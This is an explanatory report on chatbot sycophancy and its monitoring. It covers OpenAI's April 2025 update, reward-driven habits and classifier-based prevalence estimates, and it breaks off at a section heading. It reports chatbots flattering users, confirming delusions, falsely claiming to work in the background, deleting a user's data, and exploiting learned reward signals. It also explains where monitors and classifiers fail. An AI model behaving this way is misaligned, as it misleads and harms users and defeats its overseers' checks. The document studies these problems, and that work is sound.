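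Researchers at Meta tested this kind of reward more directly in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart emoji from users. Then they tuned three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight on this reward. All three also had a reward for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and one for safety, weighted 0.3.

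| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Han and colleagues assigned users to the versions at random, and each version received at least a million prompts. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, so a million replies from the baseline model would receive roughly 1,000 hearts. The version with the highest weight would receive about 280 more. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 50, so the larger gain is very unlikely to be a fluke, but the smaller one is less certain.

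The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, although the researchers describe the moderate version as a healthy balance. When they optimised too strongly for hearts, the model learned to end its replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because users often give a heart as they leave a conversation. The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely react warmly to them. Filtering such examples out of its training data barely helped.

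This is better evidence of cause and effect than OpenAI's account, because the three versions had the same training apart from one weight. It supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a heart is a different signal from a thumbs-up and a cheerful model doesn't necessarily endorse false beliefs.

Han and colleagues also found that their reward model could predict how users would respond to a new version. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. They suggest using the score to block releases that would please users less, alongside separate checks for qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. Without those checks, such a test would probably have approved OpenAI's April update.

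### Why the A/B test was misleading

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about the company's tests and decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful. One of these, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests, which compare the behaviour of users given a new version with that of users who have the old one. Four employees said users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

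OpenAI said the test included a small number of users, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Even a thousandth of them would be 500,000 people, compared with the 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT. As with pooled labels, a bigger test measures more precisely what users like, but not whether what they like is good for them.

The test had another weakness. OpenAI's A/B tests count side-by-side preferences, usage patterns, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company had just trained the model to earn better clicks. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, the training produces more flattery and the test then records an improvement. An independent check would have required a measure that the new reward didn't target, such as the number of answers that endorsed a user's mistake.

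Averages can also hide rare but serious harm. If an update slightly pleased most of 500,000 users and badly harmed one in 10,000, the 50 people harmed would barely change the average rating.

The A/B result is a reason not to expect a larger or more varied group of raters to correct a preference that most of them share. It is weaker evidence about recruiting diverse annotators, because hired annotators can follow guidelines, check facts and judge conversations that aren't their own.

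### Why the written rule and the expert testers didn't stop it

OpenAI's Model Spec already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic", but none of the company's pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy. Its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, hadn't yet become part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

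Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests, and that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The wording of the Spec was therefore not the obvious weakness, since even a clear rule can't prevent a bad release if nobody measures whether the model follows it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees that the company should have had such tests, but in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* he also asks what they would have shown. A test of factual questions, for example, might not have revealed that a model praised bad business plans.

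Before each launch, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model at length in what the company calls "vibe checks". OpenAI wrote that some testers felt the April model was "slightly off", but that the hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

The newspaper's sources describe a more specific warning than OpenAI does. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found HH off, and the article describes the model as too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if that discussion never became part of the formal test results.

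By all accounts, OpenAI released the model because users in the A/B tests had responded well. The company later called the decision "the wrong call", and Willison considers it the biggest mistake in the affair. But this case can't show that expert testers are generally more reliable than A/B tests, because the company has no reason to publish a post-mortem when testers object to an update that turns out to be fine. Comparing the two methods would require OpenAI to release the record of its testers' objections across many updates, including those that caused no trouble.

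### What monitoring caught and what it missed

Monitoring after release worked quickly in one sense, since OpenAI began to reverse the update within three days of completing the rollout. Users made this much easier by sharing screenshots of the chatbot "showering them with over-the-top praise" (CNN, 2025). One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it "has potential". In its own account, OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals its staff were watching, so it isn't possible to tell whether internal monitoring alone would have caught the problem.

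ChatGPT's behaviour had already been changing more slowly, and this had gone largely unchecked. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. The company noted the new behaviour, but its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

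The version that OpenAI restored in April, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, though less so than the one it replaced. Altman acknowledged at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

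The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In one case, the chatbot told an accountant that he was living in a computer simulation. The April update can't explain most of these cases, because it was available for only a few days and the troubling conversations continued through the spring and summer. The cases also don't show how many crises ChatGPT caused, since some of its several hundred million users would have had one anyway. They do show that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion in private for weeks without attracting the public ridicule that exposed HH.

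These harms have also led to legal action. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). Eight states sued the company in October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users and make them dependent. No court has ruled on these allegations. The cases could bring out internal records that answer questions Georgetown Law raised in 2025, such as who approved the update and how it had scored on OpenAI's own tests.

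### How later models fared

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, and it published results with its next major model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ones and made the score part of the training reward. This resembles the penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed, although theirs applies only to answers that endorse a false belief.

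On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052, and the slower reasoning version of GPT-5 scored 0.040. In early A/B tests, the fast version gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

The results from real users are more useful, because training could have improved the model's scores without making it flatter people less in ordinary use. But OpenAI didn't publish the rates behind the percentages. A 69% fall could be a drop in sycophantic answers from 10% to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also took these measurements itself. In outside tests that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe, psychiatrists at Stanford University and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at handling mental health problems.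 The Stanford group also found that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Some users disliked the change and said that GPT-5 felt colder. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and wrote that their feedback had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The Decoder reported that more than 20,000 people had signed petitions against the decision or the company's leadership. Developers who reduce sycophancy can therefore expect objections from some of the users they are trying to protect.

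### Which reforms OpenAI carried out

OpenAI kept its promise to tell the public more about smaller updates. In August 2026 it published a safety report, *GPT-5.6* (2026), for a routine change to ChatGPT's default models. The report includes tests on mental health and emotional reliance, for which OpenAI had introduced new evaluations in October 2025. As promised, the company also released its tests of how well models follow the Model Spec and surveyed the public about the Spec's contents.

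The August report has no section on sycophancy, however. OpenAI may still run those tests internally, but readers can't use the report to check whether the improvement in GPT-5 has lasted.

OpenAI's most important promise, to block a launch over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, is harder to judge. The August report describes a conflict of this kind. OpenAI tested the new GPT-5.6 Sol in long conversations about self-harm with simulated users designed to be difficult. The model's answers complied with OpenAI's policies 90.1% of the time, down from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that an online experiment had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and said it would investigate why the two tests gave different results.

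That decision looks like the one in April 2025, but the online results in 2025 showed that users liked the model, whereas in 2026 OpenAI said it had looked for undesirable answers. The simulated conversations were also deliberately harder than normal use. Without details of the online experiment, outsiders can't tell whether it was large enough to detect a rare failure.

OpenAI had also promised to give less weight to short-term reactions and more to long-term satisfaction. The GPT-5 system card doesn't report how OpenAI did this in training the models, but it states that the router, which decides which model answers a question, learns continuously from signals that include users' preferences. User approval therefore still influenced which answers people received.

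### A later habit that OpenAI traced to one reward

In April 2025, OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several personalities for ChatGPT. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how one of these, called "Nerdy", caused the company's models to start filling their answers with metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. They found that its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

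A bigger increase with GPT-5.4 led OpenAI to examine real conversations again. The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, Nerdy answers contained about 78 times as many mentions as other answers. OpenAI then compared training answers that used the creature words with answers to the same tasks that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets checked.

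The habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced it, because the data for supervised fine-tuning included example answers written by the models. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Sycophancy could spread the same way, which would fit the evidence from open models that some sycophancy is present before preference tuning.

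In both cases, people noticed the problem before any routine test detected it. OpenAI took days to act on the flattery but months to trace the goblins, partly because an occasional goblin seemed charming. Once it looked for the cause, the goblins were much easier to study, because a computer can count a word across millions of answers, while someone has to define flattery and decide whether each answer contains it. OpenAI's comparison of rewards is also firmer evidence for its account of the goblins than it offered for the April update, though this is still the company's own investigation.

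OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured words for creatures and filtered those words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and employees noticed the model mentioning goblins as soon as they tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. As an immediate fix, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt, as it had done for the flattery a year earlier.

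## Monitoring real conversations after release

Users' screenshots helped expose the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter people, but most bad answers never become public. To find problems without waiting for complaints, a developer can sample real conversations, use a language model to classify them, and estimate how often an unwanted behaviour occurs. It can then change the chatbot and measure again.

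### From a sample to a changed model

The developer first needs a fair sample of conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI drew one. The researchers picked about 1.1 million conversations at random and took one message from each, leaving out users who had told OpenAI not to train on their messages. A tool called Privacy Filter removed identifying details, and language models then sorted the messages into categories without anyone on the research team reading them.

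How common a problem looks depends on whether the developer measures the share of messages or the share of users affected. Counting messages gives someone who sends a thousand a month a thousand times the weight of someone who sends one, while counting users gives them equal weight. A problem that mainly affects a few very active people will therefore look more common as a share of messages than as a share of users.

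The developer also needs a written definition of the behaviour. For Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers sampled a million conversations, kept one per user, and used a classifier to find about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. They then used another classifier to detect sycophancy. The definition of sycophancy covered whether Claude would push back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly, and praised ideas in proportion to their merit. Like many labelling guidelines, this definition leaves a lot open to interpretation.

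Staff then check some of the classifier's verdicts by hand. Anthropic did this with a small number of conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. These users may not be typical, so the classifier could be more or less accurate on other people's conversations. Human checkers also make mistakes. An automated grader that looked for factual errors in GPT-5's answers agreed with human judgements on 75% of claims when OpenAI compared the two. Staff who examined the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch errors the humans had missed.

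Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance chats. The rate was highest in chats about spirituality, at 38%. Chats about relationships had a lower rate, 25%, but were more numerous, so they accounted for about a third of sycophantic chats. Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship chats, compared with 15% of other chats, and sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back.

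Anthropic used these findings to change its training. It wrote artificial relationship scenarios with the same kinds of pushback, had Claude give two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade how well the answers followed the constitution. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test on relationship guidance, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

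This is an unusually complete public example of monitoring that led to a change in training, but it doesn't show how much the change helped. Many other things had changed between the two models, and Anthropic makes no claim about the effect of the new training data. Anthropic also didn't publish a new measurement from ordinary traffic. The test used real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, and made the new model continue them as if it had written the flattering replies itself. Continuing from those replies makes the test hard, but the choice of conversations favours new models, because a model that flatters just as often overall, but in different situations, would still do better.

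### When the behaviour is rare

Rare behaviours are much harder to measure than common ones. Suppose that 0.1% of a million conversations, or 1,000, contain a harmful answer, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 harmful conversations and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. A developer who counted the flags would report a prevalence of 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

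If 9% of conversations contained the behaviour, the same classifier would flag 9.0%, because its false alarms would almost exactly offset the cases it missed. About 90% of its flags would be correct. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an imperfect classifier overestimates how common something is below a certain prevalence and underestimates it above that level.

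A standard correction dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that the classifier flags, here 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag, here 99%. With 1.089% of conversations flagged, the formula gives 0.00089/0.89, or 0.1%, which is correct.

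However, the developer has to know both rates very precisely. The formula would give a prevalence of 0.21% if the developer believed that specificity was 99.1%, and a prevalence below zero if it believed 98.9%. Even after staff had labelled 10,000 harmless conversations by hand, their estimate of specificity would typically be off by 0.1 percentage points, enough to cause either error.

Checking the flagged conversations works better. If staff read 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged conversations, they would find about 83 harmful ones and could estimate that the classifier had caught 900 in total, give or take about 95. Estimating how many it missed by reading a random selection of unflagged conversations would take far too long, because only one in 9,900 of them is harmful. A developer can instead test the classifier on known harmful conversations, but those may be easier to recognise than the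 ones in real traffic.

A low defect count can be as misleading as a high one. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions for customers, and estimated that it recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. On one set of conversations, it reported no defects. Correcting the count for the judge's errors can't help in that case, because if the judge never raises false alarms and flags nothing, the formula gives zero whether the judge catches 90% of defects or 1%. Only an independent check by people can show whether the conversations really had no defects.

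Many developers could reduce false alarms by using two classifiers in sequence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations and a more capable one to rate the rest. If a second classifier as accurate as the first reviewed the 10,890 flags in the example, it would keep 810 harmful conversations and only 100 harmless ones. That assumes the classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely for similar language models, so the real gain would be smaller.

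### Sensitive conversations on ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three rare problems. The last column below shows how much less often an updated GPT-5 gave unwanted answers in these conversations than the version released in August.

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | Estimated fall in unwanted answers |
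|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% |

Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025. Of 800 million users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. These are people who showed possible signs of a problem, whether or not ChatGPT had anything to do with it. Some showed signs of more than one problem, so adding the groups together would count them more than once.

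OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change the figures a lot, and compared the task to screening for a rare disease. It didn't publish the classifiers' sensitivity or specificity, so outsiders can't correct the estimates. Even a very low rate of false alarms could matter. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If a classifier wrongly flagged one message in 100,000, and one flag was enough to count a user, false alarms would add about 0.026% of users to the count, which is more than a third of the 0.07% in the table.

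The fall in unwanted answers is more useful to a developer because it measures the chatbot's behaviour in real traffic. But OpenAI gave only relative changes, as it had for sycophancy in GPT-5. OpenAI counted an answer as unwanted if it didn't fully comply with the company's detailed guides to these conversations, and used the same guides to teach the model. The company had also started sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and added other safeguards, so retraining may not explain the whole improvement.

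In a more independent check, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers in difficult conversations and found fewer undesirable ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases, so even trained professionals disagree fairly often about what a chatbot should say to someone in distress. If half of the answers were undesirable, their chance-corrected agreement would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

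The clinicians judged hard cases, as did OpenAI's automated tests, in which the share of compliant answers rose steeply.

| Subject | Fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, according to clinicians | Compliant answers in automated tests, August and October GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% | 50% → 97% |

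OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built its new tests around cases in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal answers. The 27% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT had failed nearly three quarters of users with signs of psychosis or mania. Such tests are useful for comparing models, because easy conversations would produce too few failures to count. But they don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use, and they favour a new model in the same way as Anthropic's test on relationships.

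The addendum also reports results on jailbreaks, images and factual accuracy, but none on over-refusal. A chatbot that recommended a crisis line whenever someone mentioned a bad week might do very well on the mental health test. To detect that, OpenAI would need to measure how the updated model responds to people who are merely sad or who are writing a novel about suicide.

### Looking for problems nobody has defined

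All these measurements start from a known problem. A classifier for suicidal intent wouldn't have found the goblins in ChatGPT's answers, because nobody had thought to look for them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a broader search by OpenAI. AI judges read past conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then assess whether something ChatGPT did could have caused the change, and group similar cases.

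Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. In one, ChatGPT kept promising to finish work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. In another, it responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost their data. A third user got annoyed because ChatGPT ended almost every message with the same offer of further help, a problem that a classifier reading one message at a time would have missed.

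Sheahan doesn't report the underlying rates, and a worsening mood signals only some of the violations. If users' mood worsened in 5% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations. AI judges assessed both mood and violations, so they may have been more likely to flag a violation when the user seemed unhappy.

On a test set with expert labels, more capable judges rated the severity of problems more accurately, with GPT-5 ahead of the older o3 and o3 ahead of o1. But problems were far more common in the test set than in normal traffic, so the results don't show how many false alarms the judges raise in practice.

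Users' mood is an unreliable guide to flattery, because flattery usually cheers people up, while a correct but unwelcome answer can upset them. OpenAI uses mood only to choose conversations for closer inspection and doesn't train the model to improve it. Training on mood could easily recreate the incentive that OpenAI suspects contributed to the April update.

Anthropic's tool, Clio, analyses conversations whether or not the user is unhappy (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model describes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task. Software then converts the descriptions into vectors and groups similar ones into clusters, and another model gives each cluster a title and a short summary. Staff can browse the clusters without reading the conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

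In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Anthropic also used it to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, which would have been hard to spot from any single conversation. Staff also found patterns of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged too often or not often enough. That could help with over-refusal, because a cluster of harmless requests with many flags shows which rule needs to change.

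Clio is better at finding problems than at counting them. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) points out that researchers had validated the tool on topics but not on judgements of Claude's behaviour. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find something wrong even when nothing did. The tool is also instructed to favour names that clearly describe harm, so it may apply the label "uncritical sycophancy" to a cluster of chats in which Claude merely agreed with people. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to estimate how common each category is, and clusters to understand what it contains.

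### What Anthropic found in conversations with Claude

Anthropic has used Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights, in several studies of how its chatbot affects people. Besides the study of personal guidance, these include Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) and Sharma and colleagues' study of what they call disempowerment.

| Subject | Conversations sampled | Main rates |
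|---|---|---|
| Emotional support and companionship | 4.5 million | 2.9% were personal exchanges about emotional or psychological needs; companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% |
| Disempowerment | 1.5 million | 0.076% had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality |
| Personal guidance | 1 million | About 6% asked for guidance, and 9% of those contained sycophancy |

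These rates have different denominators. Sycophancy in 9% of guidance chats corresponds to about 0.5% of all conversations in Anthropic's sample, which was limited to one per user. The studies also used different thresholds. The disempowerment study rated ordinary sycophancy as mild and counted a case as severe only if Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information.

In the 2025 study, Claude resisted what the user said or asked for in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often it should have resisted. Users sounded slightly more positive by the end, and Anthropic found the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but a flattering chatbot could produce the same result. The study didn't examine whether Claude reinforced delusions, which could be the greatest danger to a user who sounds cheerful.

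Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in real conversations with Claude, which they define as people holding inaccurate beliefs, or making judgements and taking actions that don't reflect their own values. In some conversations, Claude told users that everyday coincidences confirmed a conspiracy against them, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In others, it wrote romantic messages that users sent and then regretted. Among conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, the most common cause was sycophantic validation of what the user already believed, while outright fabrication was rare.

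The figure of 0.076%, or about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations, is uncertain. The researchers report that more than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts rating a moderate case as severe as agreement. If the classifier wrongly rated one in 2,500 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes would account for more than half of the 0.076%. The figure could also be too low, because the first screening step missed about 10% of the relevant conversations. The researchers say that their figures aren't precise estimates.

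Their comparison between subjects is more informative. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. The classifier may make more mistakes in emotional conversations, but it would have to be much less accurate there to produce a gap this large. Together with the 25% rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance, this suggests that developers should sample more heavily from personal conversations. They would find more cases per thousand conversations checked and could weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

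### What monitoring misses

#### People outside the sample

Chatterji and colleagues' sample left out people who had opted out of training, users who said they were under 18, and anyone who wasn't logged in. It also excluded deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, and business plans. Most of these exclusions protect privacy, but some may remove the people at greatest risk. For example, the sample would miss a conversation about suicide if the user had deleted it or had said they were under 18. OpenAI may use different rules for its safety monitoring, but it didn't describe them when it published its October 2025 figures.

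If a sample leaves out a fifth of users, and a problem is twice as common among them, a measured prevalence of 0.15% would mean the true figure for all users was 0.18%. Increasing the sample from one million conversations to ten million wouldn't reduce that error. Anthropic's studies also cover only its own consumer app, so they can't detect harm in a companion app that another company has built on Claude.

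#### Harms that users enjoy

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Thumbs-up ratings were more common than average in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and in those where users seemed to have adopted a false belief. They were much less common than average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, probably because many of these users said they regretted it.

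These ratings show that a developer can't count on complaints to reveal this kind of harm, though they can't show how the same people would have reacted to a more careful answer. Ordinary preference tuning may not correct the harm. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's standard preference models to pick the best. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering, even though Anthropic had trained that preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

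#### Effects that build up slowly

Most monitoring treats each conversation separately, but a person who asks a chatbot for reassurance every night may have a hundred harmless conversations that together amount to dependence. To study such patterns, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months and classified more than three million conversations without anyone reading them. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signals, which an average across all conversations would have hidden.

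The researchers also ran a 28-day randomised trial of 981 people. In both parts of the research, very heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence. The researchers assigned participants different versions of ChatGPT and different instructions, but didn't control how much they used it, so dependence may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse. A trial still lets researchers ask participants how lonely they are and whether they see other people less, which conversation logs can't reveal.

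Long conversations are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags one message in a thousand, and one flagged message is enough to flag the whole conversation, it will wrongly flag about 10% of conversations with 100 messages. A developer who doesn't adjust for this could wrongly conclude that longer conversations are more harmful. Phang and colleagues noted this bias and ran an analysis that adjusted for it.

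OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a way for ChatGPT to connect warning signs across conversations. A model writes short notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. On difficult internal tests spanning several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. These figures are not estimates for real traffic, and the notes don't cover slower problems such as growing dependence.

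#### Mistakes that the classifier shares with the chatbot

Claude models classified Claude's answers in both of Anthropic's 2026 studies. If Claude tends to treat warm agreement as good support, a classifier built on Claude may do the same and miss the flattery. Using a model from another company might help, but it could have the same tendency, and the developer would have to send it users' conversations.

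The problem gets worse when a developer also trains the chatbot against the classifier, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5's sycophancy score part of the reward. Suppose that 10% of answers are sycophantic and the classifier recognises half of them. If training removes 80% of the recognised answers and none of the others, the measured rate falls by 80%, from 5% to 1%, but the true rate falls by only 40%, from 10% to 6%. To notice the difference, the developer needs people to judge a fresh sample using labels that played no part in the training.

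### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their families, and many would object to a company searching those conversations, even for a good purpose. Consent is often weak. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that OpenAI and Microsoft let users opt out of training on their chats, while Google and Meta offered no clear way to opt out. Someone who has never opened the settings hasn't made an informed choice. Agreeing to training is also different from agreeing to monitoring, since some people might accept only one of them.

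A conversation can still identify people after their names are removed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different study from OpenAI's with the same main title, collected complete chat histories from volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its software deleted names and contact details on the participants' devices, but participants also described their workplaces, relatives and events in their lives. According to the study, no automatic method reliably removes such details.

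Clio has further privacy protections. The model that describes each conversation is instructed to leave out private details, and the software drops clusters with too few conversations or accounts. The model that summarises each cluster has the same instruction, and another model removes any summary that still contains private details. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. They acknowledge that privacy is difficult to guarantee mathematically for a tool that produces detailed text.

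*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed that an outsider could recover private medical details despite all of Clio's layers of privacy protection. The researchers tested the attack on a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats, not on Anthropic's live system. They reported the weakness to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk and described further protections it was exploring.

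Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify people from cluster summaries it planned to publish. Anthropic reports that the team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project but couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker with the abilities they assumed. The audit is good evidence that those summaries were hard to trace to individuals, but it doesn't rule out a more determined attack on a later release.

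The protections also make monitoring less accurate. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that a badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the originals. Minimum cluster sizes can also hide rare harms. If the minimum is 50, a behaviour that appears in 20 out of a million conversations will either be missing from the results or end up in a broader cluster. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially for future studies with outside researchers, which will protect users better but hide more of these cases.

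OpenAI's notes on earlier conversations may help ChatGPT recognise that someone is in danger, but they also record that person's worst moments. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's own tests, so some probably contain mistakes. A wrong note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary question as a sign of danger.

These objections apply less strongly to counts than to stored notes or detailed summaries. A developer that only wants to know how common sycophancy is can delete each conversation from its sample after classifying it and keep only the total. It can also add a little random noise to the total so the published figure barely depends on any one person. If the noise changed a count of 1,000 cases by 10, the estimated prevalence would change by only 1%, far less than the error from an imperfect classifier. Finding unknown problems requires more detail, and checking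 the classifier requires someone to read at least a few conversations. Developers could ask a random selection of users for permission to read their conversations, instead of relying on those who press the feedback button.

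## Testing with real conversations before release, and audits by outsiders

Monitoring after release can only find problems that users have already encountered. A replay test looks for problems before release by giving the new model real conversations that people had with an older one. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on four releases in the GPT-5 series.

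### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers pick a user's message at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next reply. If a user had shared a business plan, received praise for it and then asked whether to quit their job, the test would show how the new model answers.

A grader built on GPT-5 Thinking then checks each new reply for unwanted behaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real traffic and compare the share it flags there with the forecast. They also search automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has defined yet.

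The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. The grader looked for 20 behaviours, such as producing hateful content, inventing facts or claiming to work in the background.

The list did not include sycophancy or over-refusal. The closest behaviours on it were reinforcing a user's delusions and encouraging emotional reliance. The study therefore provides good evidence about replay tests in general, but little direct evidence about the harms of preference tuning.

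Replay testing should work well for sycophancy, which is fairly common. If 0.5% of replies were sycophantic, close to the per-conversation rate implied by Anthropic's guidance study, 100,000 replays would contain about 500 cases. A rise to 600 would be three times the difference that chance typically produces. A replay test with a good sycophancy grader might have caught the April 2025 update before anyone used it.

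### How accurate the forecasts were

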